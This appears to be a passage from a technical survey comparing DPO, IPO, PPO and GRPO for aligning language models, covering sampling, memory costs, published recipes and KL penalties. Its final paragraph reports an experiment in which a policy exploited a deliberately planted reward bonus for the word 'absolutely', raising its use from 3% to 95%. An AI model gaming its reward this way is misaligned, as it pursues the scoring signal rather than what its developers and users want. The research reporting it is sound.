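In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) controlled for KL divergence by plotting each policy's win rate against its divergence from the starting model. Most of their experiments used the IPO loss, and none compared PPO with DPO directly.

The offline runs trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. For the online runs, the researchers trained a separate preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new answers from the current policy. The policies and preference models had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human judgement. Tuning favoured the offline runs, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for them but only one setting for the online runs.

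Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Both methods started from the same labels, so the online runs had no extra information about the judge's preferences.

Tang and colleagues next saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. On three of the four datasets, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it was trained on the same pairs as the online policy. Wider coverage and the preference model's labels therefore cannot explain most of the gap on those datasets. The order matters because, in the online run, each pair came from the policy that was then trained on it. Light shuffling, which kept pairs close to the policy that generated them, did not hurt performance.

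One possible reason is that the squared log-ratio gap in IPO's loss, like the one in the expansion of DPO's loss, acts as a reverse-KL penalty when both answers come from the current policy. Shuffling weakens this effect because many pairs then come from a policy unlike the current one.

Tang and colleagues generated both answers in each pair with a policy that had already finished online training. Although these answers were better, training offline on them produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. This supports Rafailov and colleagues' advice to sample pairs from the reference policy, at least for the early part of training.

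Order was not always important. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, the shuffled run came close to the online one. Order also mattered little in further runs with a loss that only raised the probability of the better answer in each pair. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled runs caught up considerably on two of three tasks, but ordinary offline training improved more slowly.

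### Online DPO separates the loss from the samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied this question with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied how often DPO received answers from an updated policy, and also trained with GRPO. A checker labelled mathematics answers, and a reward model scored chat answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard. The mathematics and chat results come from separate training runs.

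| Training | Sampling model updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
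| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline and online DPO use the same loss and the same source of labels, so the gap between them comes mainly from fresh samples. The gap was 5 points on MATH-500 and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO and GRPO both use fresh samples but have different losses. They scored almost the same on mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks.

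Two details complicate the comparison. The chat runs made about 47 passes over only 1,000 prompts in 1,500 steps, so offline DPO trained repeatedly on the same answers while online DPO trained on new ones. Some runs also updated the reference along with the sampling model, which could account for part of the gain. In mathematics, answers were more likely to become very short and accuracy was more likely to fall when the reference was fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare the policies at equal KL.

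The experiments in this section separate the three differences to varying degrees:

| Comparison | Loss | Samples | Source of labels or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and ordinary DPO | Different | Different | Different |
| Online and offline IPO, in Tang and colleagues | Same | Different | Different |
| Online and shuffled IPO, in Tang and colleagues | Same | Same answers, different order | Same |
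| Online and offline DPO, in Lanchantin and colleagues | Same | Different | Same |
| Online DPO and GRPO, in Lanchantin and colleagues | Different | Fresh in both | Same |

No row in the table compares two methods that differ only in whether they use a separate reward model. The closest test is Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation, which used a reward model's scores on fixed pairs of responses and beat DPO in only some of the tests.

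Training on fresh samples from the policy does not protect abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both mathematics and chat avoided this loss.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared DPO, PPO and GRPO using the same prompts and reward model. Their DPO used answers sampled from the starting model before training, so it was offline. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning, without a written chain of reasoning:

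| Training | WildBench, against Gemini 2.5 Flash | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −53.3 | 28.8% | 70.8 |
| DPO | −44.2 | 36.2% | 71.2 |
| PPO | −27.1 | 40.6% | 62.5 |
| GRPO | −27.5 | 50.6% | 61.2 |

PPO and GRPO improved chat far more than DPO did, but they lowered the score on IFEval, which tests precise instructions such as avoiding commas. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether an answer follows such instructions. DPO may have kept its score because it moved less from the starting model. Its β was 0.1, while the KL coefficient for PPO and GRPO was 0.001, and the comparison was not at equal KL. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neither PPO nor GRPO lowered the IFEval score.

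Developers with a small budget may still prefer DPO because it is easier to run. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to train a small model for statistics, tried GRPO first. The results varied with the training settings and data mixture, and gains on one test often came with losses on another, so the project switched to DPO.

### Memory and computing costs

PPO normally needs four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model, which estimates the expected reward of an unfinished answer. GRPO replaces the value model with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, or the policy alone if the developer stores the reference's log-probabilities in advance.

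As a rough guide, a trained model with the common Adam optimiser takes 16 bytes per parameter, and a frozen one takes 2. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB |
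| DPO with the reference loaded | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored log-probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 128 GB |

These figures exclude the memory for processing text and any extra copy of the policy used for sampling. The stored log-probabilities for UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs take less than half a megabyte, at two four-byte numbers per pair. Online DPO cannot compute them before training because it generates its answers during training.

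Sampling usually adds more training time than the extra models do. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, it took more than 95% of PPO's training time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts PPO's total training cost at four to eight times that of the alternatives, although the ratio depends on answer length, hardware and the number of passes over the data.

Semi-online DPO reduces the time spent waiting for samples. If the sampling model changes only every 100 steps, other machines can generate all the answers for those steps in parallel. DPO also trains on two answers per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group, often eight or more. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the sampling model every 100 steps and matched the accuracy of fully online training, but training with the same interval was unstable for chat.

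### Published recipes

Several developers use both methods in one training run. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with new preference data in each round. Meta used β = 0.1, left formatting tokens out of the loss, and added a supervised term to keep preferred answers likely. In its 2025 announcement of Llama 4, Meta described a light DPO stage after online reinforcement learning, but did not give β or identify the reference policy.

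The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point and the reference for DPO, and it generated some of the answers in the preference data. The loss divided each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer and used β = 5. For two answers of 500 tokens each, this is the same as β = 0.01 in the ordinary DPO loss. The reinforcement learning stage started from the DPO model and used PPO with a KL penalty.

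Olmo 3 (2025), from the same institute, used the same order of stages. Its DPO pairs came from two Qwen models, not from the reference policy. The reinforcement-learning stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty.

DeepSeek-R1 (2025) used GRPO and had no DPO stage. For R1-Zero, the version trained without supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved within each 400-step period but did not keep the final model near the original one.

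OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the loss, reference policy or β used to train their leading models. Xu and colleagues describe ChatGPT and Claude as trained with PPO, but that applies to early versions at most.

### Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty or none

DAPO (2025), a reinforcement-learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. Its developers argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Mistral also dropped the penalty for its reasoning model Magistral (2025), after finding that the policy moved far from the reference even with the penalty, and that the benefit did not justify the compute needed to run the reference model as well.

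Other developers kept some form of penalty. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) with a corrected KL estimator and adjusted the penalty's strength for each domain. It reported that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 (2025) with a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. Like PPO's clipping, this limits each update but not the total drift.

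The case for a KL penalty is stronger with a learned reward model than with a reliable checker. But the penalty had a modest effect in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, where PPO scored 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 with β = 0.05 and 0.629 with β = 0.2. These scores came from another reward model, which may have shared some errors with the one used in training.

To test the effect of a known reward error, Bhaskar and colleagues added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to the reward of any answer containing the word "absolutely", and trained with reinforcement learning as before. Within 100 steps, the share of such answers rose from 3% to 95%. If only the frequency of the word changed, the increase would add about 3.1 nats of KL. At their usual coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.003 points, compared with an average reward gain of more than 6. Even if the reward were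 rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the gain would be about 0.46. A penalty that small can do almost nothing to prevent a simple exploit, even though the objective still includes the reference policy.
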